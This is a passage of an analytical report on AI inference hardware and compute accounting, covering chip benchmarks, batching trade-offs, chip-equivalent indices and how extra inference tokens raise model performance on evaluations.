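| Peak 4-bit rate (trillion FLOP/s) | 10,000 | 15,000 | 1.5 |
| Peak 8-bit rate (trillion FLOP/s) | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1.0 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 8 | 8 | 1.0 |
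| Memory capacity (GB) | 192 | 288 | 1.5 |

These specifications, from SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*, are a problem for compute counts because the result depends on the arithmetic precision used. Measured in H100-equivalents, the GB300 counts the same as the GB200 at 8-bit speed but 50% more at 4-bit speed.

In the Kimi K2.6 example, the GB300's faster 4-bit arithmetic makes no difference below the crossover, where memory limits the speed. Above it, the maximum output rises by only 22% to 26%, although peak 4-bit speed is 50% higher. About 0.8 ms of the 1.3 to 1.5 ms of arithmetic per user runs at 4 bits, and the GB300 cuts that 0.8 ms by a third. The rest is attention at 8 bits, where the two chips have the same peak speed.

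Benchmarks show gains on both sides of that range:

| Model and test | Condition | GB300 output per chip relative to GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5/K2.6, 8,000 input tokens | 141 tokens per second per user | 1.05 |
| Kimi K2.5/K2.6, 8,000 input tokens | 64 tokens per second per user | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek-R1, MLPerf | Limits on response time | 1.25 |
| DeepSeek-R1, MLPerf | No limit on response time | 1.45 |
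| DeepSeek-R1, 128,000 input tokens | Maximum output | 1.53 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 8,000 input tokens | 16 tokens per second per user | 1.20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 8,000 input tokens | 27 tokens per second per user | 2.83 |

The results in SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T* fit the theory well. Fast responses require small batches, so the chips spend most of their time waiting for memory and the extra arithmetic capacity goes largely unused. The GB200 was also 12% to 18% cheaper per token in these tests.

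The two results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark, come from Nvidia. With no limit on response time, a server can use very large batches, and the GB300's gain comes close to its 50% advantage in 4-bit arithmetic. The gain falls to 25% when the server has to start answering within two seconds and deliver at least 12.5 tokens per second to each user. The result with no time limit looks like the best case for counting peak arithmetic, but the GB300's memory is also 50% larger, so the results don't prove that arithmetic caused the gain.

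Memory capacity clearly matters in the other tests. Zhao and Liu argue that the roofline model leaves out this limit, because a chip can run out of room for KV caches before it reaches its peak arithmetic rate or bandwidth. For DeepSeek-R1, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB300 NVL72* (2026) calculates that each token uses 35,136 bytes of KV cache, so a request with 128,000 input and 8,000 output tokens needs almost 5 GB. With a quarter of the memory set aside for other uses and 40 GB for parameters, a GB300 has room for about 40 such requests and a GB200 for 24. The GB300 holds about 70% more requests with 50% more memory because the parameters take up the same space on both chips.

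LMSYS, a group that develops serving software, attributes the 53% gain on long prompts to this extra room, but that may not be the full explanation. If output depended only on the speed of memory reads, going from 24 requests to 40 would raise it by only about 12%, because most of the data to be read would be the requests' own KV caches. Faster prefill may account for some of the rest. The GB300 has circuits that compute the softmax, one step of attention, twice as fast, and LMSYS found that they made the attention calculation 1.35 times faster. FLOP/s figures don't include these circuits.

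The largest gain, 2.83 times, is for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose parameters take about 800 GB. Four GB300s have 1,152 GB of memory in total, enough to hold the parameters, but four GB200s have only 768 GB. SemiAnalysis attributes the gain to the extra memory, which allowed larger batches in prefill and so kept the decode chips busy. The advantage is much smaller at slower and faster response speeds. The comparison uses the best settings that SemiAnalysis tested on each chip, so better settings for the GB200 could narrow the gap.

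Extra arithmetic speed therefore helps most when batches are large, the model processes a lot of new text for each token it writes, and the software uses the number format in which the chip got faster. It helps little when users want fast responses or when most of the work is decode.

### Batching and response speed

Larger batches produce more tokens in total but deliver them to each user more slowly, because every user has to wait for the whole batch to finish each step. The GB200 benchmark with Kimi K2.5 shows the trade-off:

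| Requests at once | Tokens per second per chip | Tokens per second per user |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 231 | 141 |
| 32 | 1,230 | 97 |
| 512 | 6,885 | 49 |
| 4,096 | 12,576 | 36 |

Two companies with identical chips and the same model could therefore differ tenfold in total output because one promised its users about 100 tokens per second and the other about 36. (SemiAnalysis also changed how it grouped the chips between some of these settings, so batch size doesn't explain the whole difference.) For this reason, SemiAnalysis' *Throughput* recommends comparing systems at the response speed the application needs.

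Some developers offer this trade-off to customers. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX, discusses "fast modes" that cost six times as much for 2.5 times the speed. He attributes the price mainly to batch size, and says that serving users without batching can cost up to a thousand times more per token. Paying more can raise the speed only so far. In Epoch AI's calibration, the fixed delay of 5 ms per token alone would limit each user to 200 tokens per second, unless the model produced more than one token per step.

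A company that moves work from live conversations to overnight jobs can use larger batches and get more tokens from the same chips, while the chip-hours it reports for inference may stay the same.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding lets a model produce several tokens per step. A small draft model, or an extra part built into the main model, guesses the next few tokens. The main model then checks the guesses in parallel and keeps those that match its own predictions. It fetches its parameters once for the whole group, so each accepted guess saves a step. In LMSYS's tests with DeepSeek-R1, each step produced 2.37 tokens on average.

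Speculative decoding uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle, so the amount of idle capacity limits the gain (*Scaling LLM Speculative Decoding*, 2025). Batching uses the same idle capacity. In *Speculative Decoding* (2026), larger batches raised total output but reduced the relative gain from guessing, because the chips had less time to spare for checking guesses that turned out to be wrong. In *AgentSpec* (2026), one speculative method made a coding agent more than 2.5 times faster with a single request, but the speculative methods became slower than ordinary decoding when the software could batch more than 32 requests.

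Epoch AI's estimate of a 1.6- to 2-fold gain is compatible with this for a system that still has idle arithmetic capacity. The estimate assumes that speculative decoding triples decode speed at a given batch size. In the Kimi K2.6 example without the efficiency corrections, this cuts the memory time to a third and lowers the crossover from about 1,000 users to fewer than 260. With 500 users, output rises from 447,000 tokens per second to between 667,000 and 769,000. With 2,000 users, output doesn't rise because arithmetic is already the limit.

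Speculative decoding can make responses faster instead of increasing the total number of tokens served. When LMSYS turned it on for the GB300, the speed for each user rose from 23 to 43 tokens per second, while total output per chip stayed almost the same. On the GB200, total output rose by 14%.

### Running prefill and decode on different chips

When the same chips handle both prefill and decode, a long new prompt can delay other users' next tokens. Many operators now use disaggregated serving, in which one group of chips handles prefill and sends the KV cache to another group for decode. Each group can then use the batch size that suits its task.

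The best division of chips between prefill and decode depends on the workload. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) measured 26,156 input tokens per second per GB200 in prefill and 13,386 output tokens per second per GB200 in decode. Suppose these rates hold for a rack of 72 chips. If users send as many tokens as they receive, the best division is about 24 chips for prefill and 48 for decode, and the rack produces about 630,000 output tokens per second. If they send eight times as many as they receive, the best division is 58 for prefill and 14 for decode, and output is about 190,000 tokens per second. An operator who kept the first division for the second workload would get only about 78,000, because most of the decode chips would be idle.

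Fast connections between chips make a large difference too. In SemiAnalysis' tests with Kimi K2.5, the GB200 rack produced 3.1 times as many tokens per chip at its peak as a system of B200s. Nvidia's fast links connect all 72 chips in a GB200 rack but only eight chips in a B200 server. Operators can spread the parts of a mixture-of-experts model over more chips in the rack, so each chip reads fewer parameters at each step. The chips must then exchange data about 120 times in each pass through the model, and the ordinary network beyond the fast links is 18 times slower.

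That comparison also includes the effect of disaggregated serving, which only the GB200 system used. In SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B*, both systems used it, and the GB200 still produced up to 4.4 times as many tokens per chip. So the connections seem to matter a great deal on their own, and a plain count of chips would not reflect this difference.

Chip makers have begun to build separate hardware for the two stages. In March 2026, Nvidia announced the Groq 3 LPU, which works alongside its Rubin chips, the generation after Blackwell. AI Central's *The Inference Stack* (2026) reports that an LPU has a memory bandwidth of 150 TB/s, while a Rubin chip has 22 TB/s, but the LPU has only 0.5 GB of this fast memory, compared with Rubin's 288 GB. A rack of 256 LPUs holds 128 GB, so the parameters of Kimi K2.6 would fill about four racks. In Nvidia's design, the Rubin chips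 handle prefill and attention, and the LPUs handle most of the other calculations in decode. Nvidia claims that the combination produces 35 times as many tokens per megawatt as Blackwell alone.

Software can also raise output after the chips are installed. In the MLPerf results that Nvidia published in September 2025, each GB300 processed 5,842 tokens per second running DeepSeek-R1 with no limit on response time. In the next round, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*, 288 GB300s together reached 2.49 million tokens per second in the same test. That is about 8,600 per chip, almost 50% more on the same hardware.

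## Chip-equivalent units and measures built for inference

Anyone who adds up different AI chips has to give each type a weight. The most common weight, the H100-equivalent, reflects only peak arithmetic speed, not memory, fast links or software. In November 2026, Epoch AI published an index designed for inference that gives some chips very different weights.

### The H100-equivalent

The H100-equivalent compares chips by their peak 8-bit speeds. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses speeds for "dense" operations, not the higher rates that manufacturers quote for calculations in which many of the numbers are zero. Epoch AI chose the H100 as the reference because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Amazon's Trainium2 counts as about two thirds of an H100. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates that Amazon had deployed 2 to 3 million Trainium2 chips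 by the end of 2025, which comes to 1.3 to 2 million H100-equivalents.

A chip's weight in chip-equivalent units can change with the number format. AI 2027 gives the H100 a total processing performance of about 15,800. This US export-control measure multiplies a chip's peak rate by the number of bits, so the figure implies about 990 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,975 trillion at 8 bits. The H100 has no faster mode for 4-bit numbers, so at best it handles them at its 8-bit speed.

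| Number format | H100 (trillion operations per second) | GB200 (trillion operations per second) | Weight of a GB200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 990 | 2,500 | 2.5 |
| 8-bit | 1,975 | 5,000 | 2.5 |
| 4-bit | 1,975 | 10,000 | 5.1 |

A GB300 counts as 2.5 H100s at 8-bit precision and 7.6 at 4-bit. The 1.5 million GB300s that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 therefore count as either 3.8 million or 11.4 million H100-equivalents.

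Epoch AI compares chips at 8 bits because it believes this format is now common in inference and training at the major developers. It adds that the choice rarely matters, since a chip's speed usually doubles when the number of bits halves. This holds for the H100 and GB200 at 16 and 8 bits, but not at 4. IFP, a think tank in Washington, describes Blackwell chips as substantially more powerful than the older Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) when 4-bit performance counts. Yet weighting chips by 4-bit performance would overstate Blackwell's lead in training runs that use 8 or 16 bits, and in the parts of inference, such as attention, that often run at 8 bits.

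*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports 16-bit FLOP/s, which for most chips is half the 8-bit figure. A reader who compared its numbers with an 8-bit series without converting them would mistake the difference in precision for a doubling of compute.

Chip specifications are sometimes uncertain too. Published 16-bit ratings for Huawei's Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second, so one chip could count as 0.28 to 0.41 H100-equivalents. For the newer 910C, You et al. found no published 8-bit rating and assumed it was about twice the 16-bit one.

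### The world total and its growth

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative AI compute at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the release to January 8, 2026. Epoch AI later estimated about 20 million for the end of 2025. The stock was growing by roughly a third each quarter, so the first figure may not have included the last few months of sales.

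Epoch AI estimates that computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. Emberson writes in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* that this trend line fits the amount of computing sold each quarter, not the accumulated stock.

Epoch AI found that growth in quarterly additions slowed from roughly sixfold in 2023, when H100 sales took off, to about 2.5-fold a year from 2024. A three-year forecast would have quarterly sales growing 36-fold at the older rate of about 3.3-fold a year, but 16-fold at the newer one. There are signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had not recognised any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

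The total covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and leaves out smaller designers such as Groq and Cerebras. Epoch AI counts chips from delivery, although some take months to start running, and doesn't subtract retired chips. Including retired chips probably makes little difference, because with the stock growing 2.6- to 3.3-fold a year, chips more than two years old make up only 9% to 15% of it.

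For most of the estimates, the top of the 90% interval is about twice the bottom. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia, which accounts for over 60% of the total, and least confident about Amazon.

### World memory bandwidth

Epoch AI has also estimated the total memory bandwidth of the chips sold by multiplying shipments by each chip's bandwidth. The main difficulty was that Nvidia reports sales of the H100 and H200 together. The two chips have the same peak arithmetic speed, so the mix doesn't affect the number of H100-equivalents, but the H200 has faster memory and 76% more of it. Epoch AI modelled the switch from the H100 to the H200 as an S-shaped curve and favoured the curves that best matched six pieces of evidence, such as reports that imply production of about 2 million H200s.

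The total is 68 to 75 million terabytes (TB) per second, depending on assumptions about which versions of each chip sold best. It has grown by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year, faster than arithmetic capacity.

If this total covers roughly the same stock as the 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, the average bandwidth is 3.4 to 3.8 TB per second per H100-equivalent. A GB200 or GB300 has 8 TB per second and counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, so it has 3.2 TB per second per H100-equivalent. Blackwell chips therefore have slightly less bandwidth per unit of 8-bit arithmetic than the average chip, so bandwidth may stop growing faster than arithmetic as they make up more of the stock.

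### The Inference Performance Index

Neither total shows how many users the chips could serve. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which Jason Li introduced in a November 2026 report, estimates how many requests a chip can handle at once when running AI agents. The Russian technology site iXBT describes the method in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* ("Total AI chip capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year").

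Each request in the index's reference workload has 262,000 tokens of earlier text already in the KV cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process. The result depends on arithmetic speed, support for low-precision formats, memory capacity, memory bandwidth and the speed of data exchange between chips.

The cache removes most of the arithmetic, since the chips would otherwise have to run more than 260 times as many tokens through the network. But it takes up a lot of memory. In Epoch AI's calculations for Kimi K2.6, 8,000 tokens need a cache of about 280 megabytes, so 262,000 tokens would need about 9.2 gigabytes. Caches of that size for 1,000 users on a rack would take up about 9.2 terabytes, about 18 times as much as the model's parameters.

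On this index, one GB300 equals about eight H200s, but its weight in H100-equivalents is only 2.5 times the H200's. Epoch AI expects the VR200, a Rubin chip, to equal about 2.2 GB300s.

iXBT reports that the world's capacity for agent workloads grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1. Peak 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's own summary gives the same two growth figures. The table shows which chips made up the inference capacity in mid-2026.

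| Chips | Share of agent inference capacity |
|---|---|
| B300 and GB300 | 47% |
| B200 and GB200 | 26% |
| Google TPUv7 | 14% |
| All others | 13% |

Blackwell chips (the B and GB series) made up 73% of inference capacity but only 50% of peak arithmetic capacity, so they provided about 2.7 times as much inference capacity per H100-equivalent as the rest of the stock.

The index estimates what the hardware could do in theory, without accounting for the maturity of the software or the efficiency of particular models. When Epoch AI checked it against Kimi K3, a newer model from the maker of K2.6, the GB300's measured throughput was about half the estimate.

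If every chip fell short of its estimate by the same proportion, an error of that size wouldn't affect the growth rate or the shares. But if the H200 reached 80% of its estimate and the GB300 reached 50%, a GB300 would be worth five H200s instead of eight. If the H200 reached only 25% and the GB300 still reached 50%, a GB300 would be worth 16 H200s. Checking the GB300 alone isn't enough to tell which ratio is closer to the truth.

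### Model size and the memory left for users

Memory capacity helps explain why the GB300 does so well on long cached texts. A server has to hold the model's parameters before it can store anything for its users, so a large model can fill most of a small server. An H200 has about 141 GB of memory and usually sits in an eight-chip server with 1,128 GB in total. A GB300 rack has 72 chips and 20,700 GB. The table divides the memory left after loading the parameters by the number of chips.

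| Model | Parameters | Left per H200 | Left per GB300 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 500 GB | 79 GB | 281 GB | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 800 GB | 41 GB | 277 GB | 6.8 |
| Kimi K3, at 4 bits | 1,400 GB | Doesn't fit | 269 GB | – |

The GB300 has twice as much memory as the H200, but several times as much room for caches once a large model is loaded. With a small model that takes up almost no memory, the ratio of cache room would fall to about 2. This calculation is simpler than the index, but it shows how much the weight given to a chip can depend on the model.

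Kimi K3 needs at least two H200 servers, which must exchange data over a slower network. According to Tom's Hardware, its maker, Moonshot, recommends groups of 64 or more linked chips. SemiAnalysis explains that operators can also move idle caches to ordinary computer memory or solid-state drives. This frees memory on the chips, but the server must bring each cache back quickly when its user returns.

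### Growth of 3.4-fold or 4.6-fold

The 4.6-fold growth seems to conflict with Epoch AI's May 2026 article, which concluded that inference capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year. The article estimated that arithmetic capacity was growing at that rate and memory bandwidth 4.1-fold, and argued that the slower of the two would determine long-run growth. It found little difference between requests with 8,000 input tokens and those with 128,000.

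This is partly because the two estimates use different workloads. In the May model all the input is new, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In the November index nearly all the input comes from the cache, so memory matters much more. A request with 128,000 new tokens and one with 262,000 cached tokens are both long, but they put very different demands on a chip.

The periods also differ. The May article used long-run trends to project the capacity of Blackwell chips from 2026 to 2032, while the index compares the whole stock at two past dates a year apart. During that year, 8-bit capacity grew 2.6-fold, well below the May article's trend of 3.4-fold.

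The year also included much of the one-time move from Hopper to Blackwell. If all the world's 8-bit capacity in mid-2026 had come from Blackwell chips, with the same mix of models, the inference total would have been 46% higher, which is the most that replacing other chips with Blackwell could still add. Further gains would have to come from selling more chips or from new designs such as Rubin.

Bandwidth probably doesn't account for the whole difference either. The May article allowed for growth of up to 4.1-fold while memory bandwidth was the main limit, but the index's range starts at 4.2-fold. Memory capacity, faster links and 4-bit arithmetic may account for the rest.

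The 4.6-fold annual growth rate is a poor basis for forecasts. iXBT reports that chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier. If sales kept growing at that rate, growth in the total stock would gradually slow to 3.3-fold a year. This is close to the 3.4-fold rate in the May article, though partly by coincidence, because the two figures come from different workloads. Over three years, capacity would grow 97-fold at 4.6-fold a year, but 36-fold at 3.3-fold a year.

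### Benchmarks with real agent sessions

Benchmarks can test the index's weights by running actual models and software. SemiAnalysis' AgentX replays recorded sessions of coding agents. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* explains that the text in these sessions grows with every turn and that the server takes most of each request from its cache. The benchmark therefore also tests how well the software sends each conversation to the chips that hold its cache.

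Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, has a similar benchmark called AA-AgentPerf. It adds agents until the system can no longer meet set targets for each agent's output speed and time to first token. The main result is the number of agents per megawatt, because power supply increasingly limits AI capacity.

The table compares the GB300 with the H200 on these benchmarks and on the two chip weights. The AA-AgentPerf results come from Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, and the AgentX results from Nvidia.

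| Measure | GB300 relative to H200 |
|---|---|
| H100-equivalents, per chip | 2.5 |
| Inference Performance Index, per chip | 8 |
| AA-AgentPerf, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, per chip | 41 |
| AA-AgentPerf, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, per megawatt | 24 |
| AgentX, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, per megawatt | up to 15 |
| AgentX, Kimi K3, per megawatt | up to 80 |

In AA-AgentPerf, each GB300 supported 57.5 agents and each H200 supported 1.4. The GB300's lead per megawatt is smaller because it uses more power, about 1.7 times as much as an H200 according to these results.

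The GB300's lead is larger in the benchmarks than in the index, even though the chip reached only half its estimated throughput on Kimi K3. One likely reason is that AA-AgentPerf counts only agents served fast enough to meet its speed targets, and an H200 might serve many more if they could wait longer. The "up to" figures in the table are also maximum gains, and Nvidia has an interest in showing its newest products at their best. For example, it claims that a Rubin rack achieves up to 30 times the GB300's throughput per megawatt when each user gets 160 tokens per second. That is hard to compare with the index's 2.2, which is per chip and not for that response speed.

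Blackwell's lead is smaller with models that need less memory. In October 2025, Nvidia reported results from InferenceMAX, an earlier SemiAnalysis benchmark with fixed request lengths. A GB200 rack performed 15 times as well as the H200 on DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. On Llama 3.3 70B, a B200 produced just over four times as many tokens per chip as an H200. That model fits on a single chip, so fast links between chips matter much less.

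### Ranking chips across workloads

Comparisons within the Blackwell generation show that even one arithmetic weight is hard to choose. The table gives output per chip, calculated from the newer MLPerf results in Nvidia's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能* ("Inference performance of data-centre deep learning"). The B300 and B200 are the Blackwell versions used in eight-chip servers.

| Model | GB300 relative to GB200 | B300 relative to B200 |
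|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.28 | 1.20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 1.39 | 0.99 |

Every GB300 result falls between the two peak-speed ratios, 1.0 at 8 bits and 1.5 at 4 bits. The B300 showed no gain on Qwen3-VL, but different companies ran the two systems, so software differences may explain that result.

Software can also change a chip's relative value after it goes on sale. In the September 2025 MLPerf round, the GB300 led the GB200 by 45% on DeepSeek-R1 with no limit on response time. In the newer results, both chips are faster, but the GB200 improved more, so the lead is 28%.

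Which chip ranks higher can depend on the test. In SemiAnalysis' tests of large models, the GB200 rack produced several times as many tokens per chip as B200 servers. In the MLPerf test with DeepSeek-R1, the B200 produced slightly more, at about 7,300 tokens per second per chip compared with 6,750 for the GB200. Very large batches keep the chips busy without the rack's fast links, so a total that gave the GB200 extra weight for those links would overstate its value for this kind of work.

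No single index can rank all chips for all workloads. Zhao and Liu point out that the balance between arithmetic, memory bandwidth and memory capacity varies widely between chatbots, computer-using agents and different model designs. They expect chips to become more specialised, citing Nvidia's Rubin CPX, which is designed for prefill. On its own, that chip would be a poor fit for a workload with almost all its text already cached.

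An index is most reliable when one chip is at least as good as another in every respect that affects the work. In other cases, an analyst can recalculate the totals with different weights and see whether the ranking changes. Suppose one company has 1 million GB300s and another has 3 million H200s. The second company leads by 3 million to 2.5 million in H100-equivalents, so it has more peak 8-bit arithmetic for training. But on the Inference Performance Index, the first company's chips are equivalent to 8 million H200s, and it could serve about 2.7 times as many agents as the second.

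## How computation spent on one task raises performance

Based on tests in *More compute, more capability*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the best models, given 2.5 million tokens per task, had an 80% success rate on hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours. With 50 million tokens, they had the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. The extra tokens didn't change the models' training compute. But a company with a fixed supply of tokens could handle only a twentieth as many tasks if each used 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million.

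### Ways to spend more on one task

The simplest way to spend more computation on a task is to let the model write more before it answers. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in late 2024, first produce a long chain of intermediate steps. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) explains that this helps a model break a complex task into parts and correct its own mistakes. Each extra token requires another 2 FLOP per active parameter, so a chain ten times as long takes at least ten times as much computation.

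A model can also make many separate attempts. If each attempt has the same independent probability p of success, then

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, ten attempts give a 40% chance of at least one correct answer, and a hundred give more than 99%. The user benefits only if there is a way to tell which attempt is right. A programmer can run automatic tests on each version of a program, but nobody has an equally easy test for medical advice.

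Search combines the two methods. The model proposes several next steps, judges how promising each one is, and continues from the best. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) traces this approach to games. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue examined over 100 million positions per second. AlphaGo, DeepMind's system for the game of Go, used one trained network to propose moves and another to judge positions. It reached superhuman strength while examining far fewer positions than Deep Blue, although Go is the more complex game.

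AI agents use computation over long runs in which they write code, run it, read the result and try again. For 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent needed with the time a skilled person would take. Tasks that would take a person a minute took thousands of tokens, hour-long tasks took millions, and week-long tasks would take billions. These round figures rise more steeply than the curve AISI fitted to the data, so they are only rough.

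### The exchange rate between training and inference

If more inference can make up for less training, the exchange rate between them is the extra inference compute per task that offsets a tenfold cut in training compute. Researchers usually count both in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. At a rate of 1.5, a model with a tenth of the training compute needs 10^1.5 (about 32) times as much inference compute per task to perform equally well.

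*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Andy Jones, 2021) is an early study of how training compute can substitute for search. Jones trained agents to play Hex, a two-player board game, using a neural network combined with tree search. With ten times the training compute, an agent needed about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well.

Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, repeated and extended the Hex experiment and found that the rate at which inference compute can replace training compute changes with the level of play. For weak agents, it took about 1.6 orders of magnitude more inference compute to replace one order of magnitude of training compute. For strong agents, 1.1 orders of magnitude more inference compute could replace 1.6 of training compute. Close to perfect play, the two could no longer be traded, because larger networks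 could not reach that level without more search.

They also estimated how far other techniques can stretch the trade:

| Technique | Largest change in training compute | Largest change in inference compute |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search in games | 40-fold | 40-fold |
| Many attempts, expensive checking | 10-fold | 28-fold |
| Many attempts, cheap checking | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |
| Smaller model trained on more text | 16-fold | 5-fold |

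The first three rows show how much training compute a developer could save by using more compute for inference. The last row shows the reverse, where extra training reduces the compute needed for each answer. The million-fold range for tasks with easily checked answers comes only from programming problems and formal mathematics, and Villalobos and Atkinson didn't expect many economically important tasks to be like these. They thought combining techniques could save a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute, with the saving limited because techniques that work in similar ways interfere with each other.

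Two papers from 2024 tested the trade-off on language models. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, by Snell, Lee and colleagues, chose how to use extra computation based on the difficulty of each mathematics problem. With the same total FLOP, a small model could then beat one 14 times larger, but only on problems that the small model sometimes solved without the extra computation. *Large Language Monkeys*, by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, gave a model up to 250 attempts at fixing each real software bug. The share of bugs for which at least one attempt passed the tests rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. On mathematics problems without such tests, answers were chosen by majority vote or with a scoring model, and the results of both methods stopped improving after several hundred attempts.

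Reasoning models complicate the measurement because they are trained differently from ordinary models and also write more. Ruiloba Portilla reports a tenfold "compute-equivalent gain" on three tests of science and mathematics, meaning that an ordinary model of similar size would have needed ten times the training compute to match the reasoning model. Part of this gain comes from the extra reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason, so inference compute doesn't account for all of it. Other additions after pre-training can bring similar gains. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* estimates that some are equivalent to 5 to 20 times the training compute, for less than 1% of the cost.

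Ruiloba Portilla also compared published scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens to reach the score that models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP reached with 111,300 tokens. He gives the exchange rate as 1.4, but these token counts differ by a factor of 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude. The rate in FLOP is probably even lower, because models with less training compute tend to be smaller and use less computation per token. If model size grew with the square root of training compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, the smaller models would need only about 4.5 times the inference FLOP. The comparison also mixes models from different developers and years.

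GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, but Epoch AI argued in 2025 that it probably used less training compute. Epoch AI's explanation was that OpenAI was getting more out of reinforcement learning on a smaller model than out of a larger pre-training run. OpenAI hasn't published training compute for either model. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, ranking the two models by training FLOP would put them in the wrong order. The comparison doesn't isolate how much of GPT-5's advantage came from longer reasoning, because its data and training methods were also newer.

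### AISI's tests with different token budgets

Giving the same model different budgets isolates the effect of inference more cleanly. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) did this at AISI with six OpenAI and Anthropic models in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Each model had ten runs at every task and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs, it was told whether each answer was correct. When the text became too long, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary.

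The table shows the average gain from raising each benchmark's usual budget to the largest one in the study. The last column gives that gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Subject | Token budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 to 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
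| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench's gain looks small mainly because its budget rose by only 37%. All six models were still improving when they reached the limit. The FrontierMath result is less certain than it looks because the test had only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

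HealthBench scores barely changed with a token budget more than 600 times as large, but the models hardly used the extra tokens. Without feedback, every run ended because the model kept submitting equivalent answers, not because it ran out of tokens. So these models didn't find a use for the extra computation on their own, but another method might.

AISI saw steadier gains on hacking tasks. In its March 2026 study with the security company Irregular, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8% of the tasks needed between 10 and 50 million tokens. On a simulated company network that would take an expert about 20 hours to break into, no model succeeded with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI found that the performance of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on such networks was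 still improving at its limit of 100 million tokens.

Differences in how much computation tasks need can explain the logarithmic pattern. A model's chance of solving a single task usually goes from near zero to near certainty over a limited range of budgets. If the tasks in a test are spread evenly over many orders of magnitude of required computation, each tenfold increase in budget brings an equal number of new tasks within reach, so the average score rises in a straight line against the logarithm of the budget. The rise ends when the model can solve every task in the test, or when it can't solve the remaining tasks at any budget.

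This also means that each further gain takes more computation than the last. AISI gives the example of a model whose success rate rises from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million. If every attempt used its full budget, the model would need 40 million tokens per success at the lower limit and 167 million, about four times as many, at the higher one. In AISI's own data, the number of tokens per success first fell as the budget grew, because very short attempts almost never succeeded, and then rose as failed attempts ran longer.

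Newer models make better use of large budgets. In the AISI tests, one model could complete tasks of about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. With the same increase in tokens, the best models went from 2 hours to 14. As a result, the estimated rate of progress over the past year was about 60% higher at the larger budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models improved mostly by solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently. Newer models also used fewer tokens per solution on four of six benchmarks, but not on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

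### Open mathematics problems at $300 each

In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presented results on 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a catalogue of Erdős's problems, had selected ones that were still unsolved in August and important enough for a solution to merit a paper in a high-level journal. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. The models had to write their proofs or disproofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, so that software could check every step.

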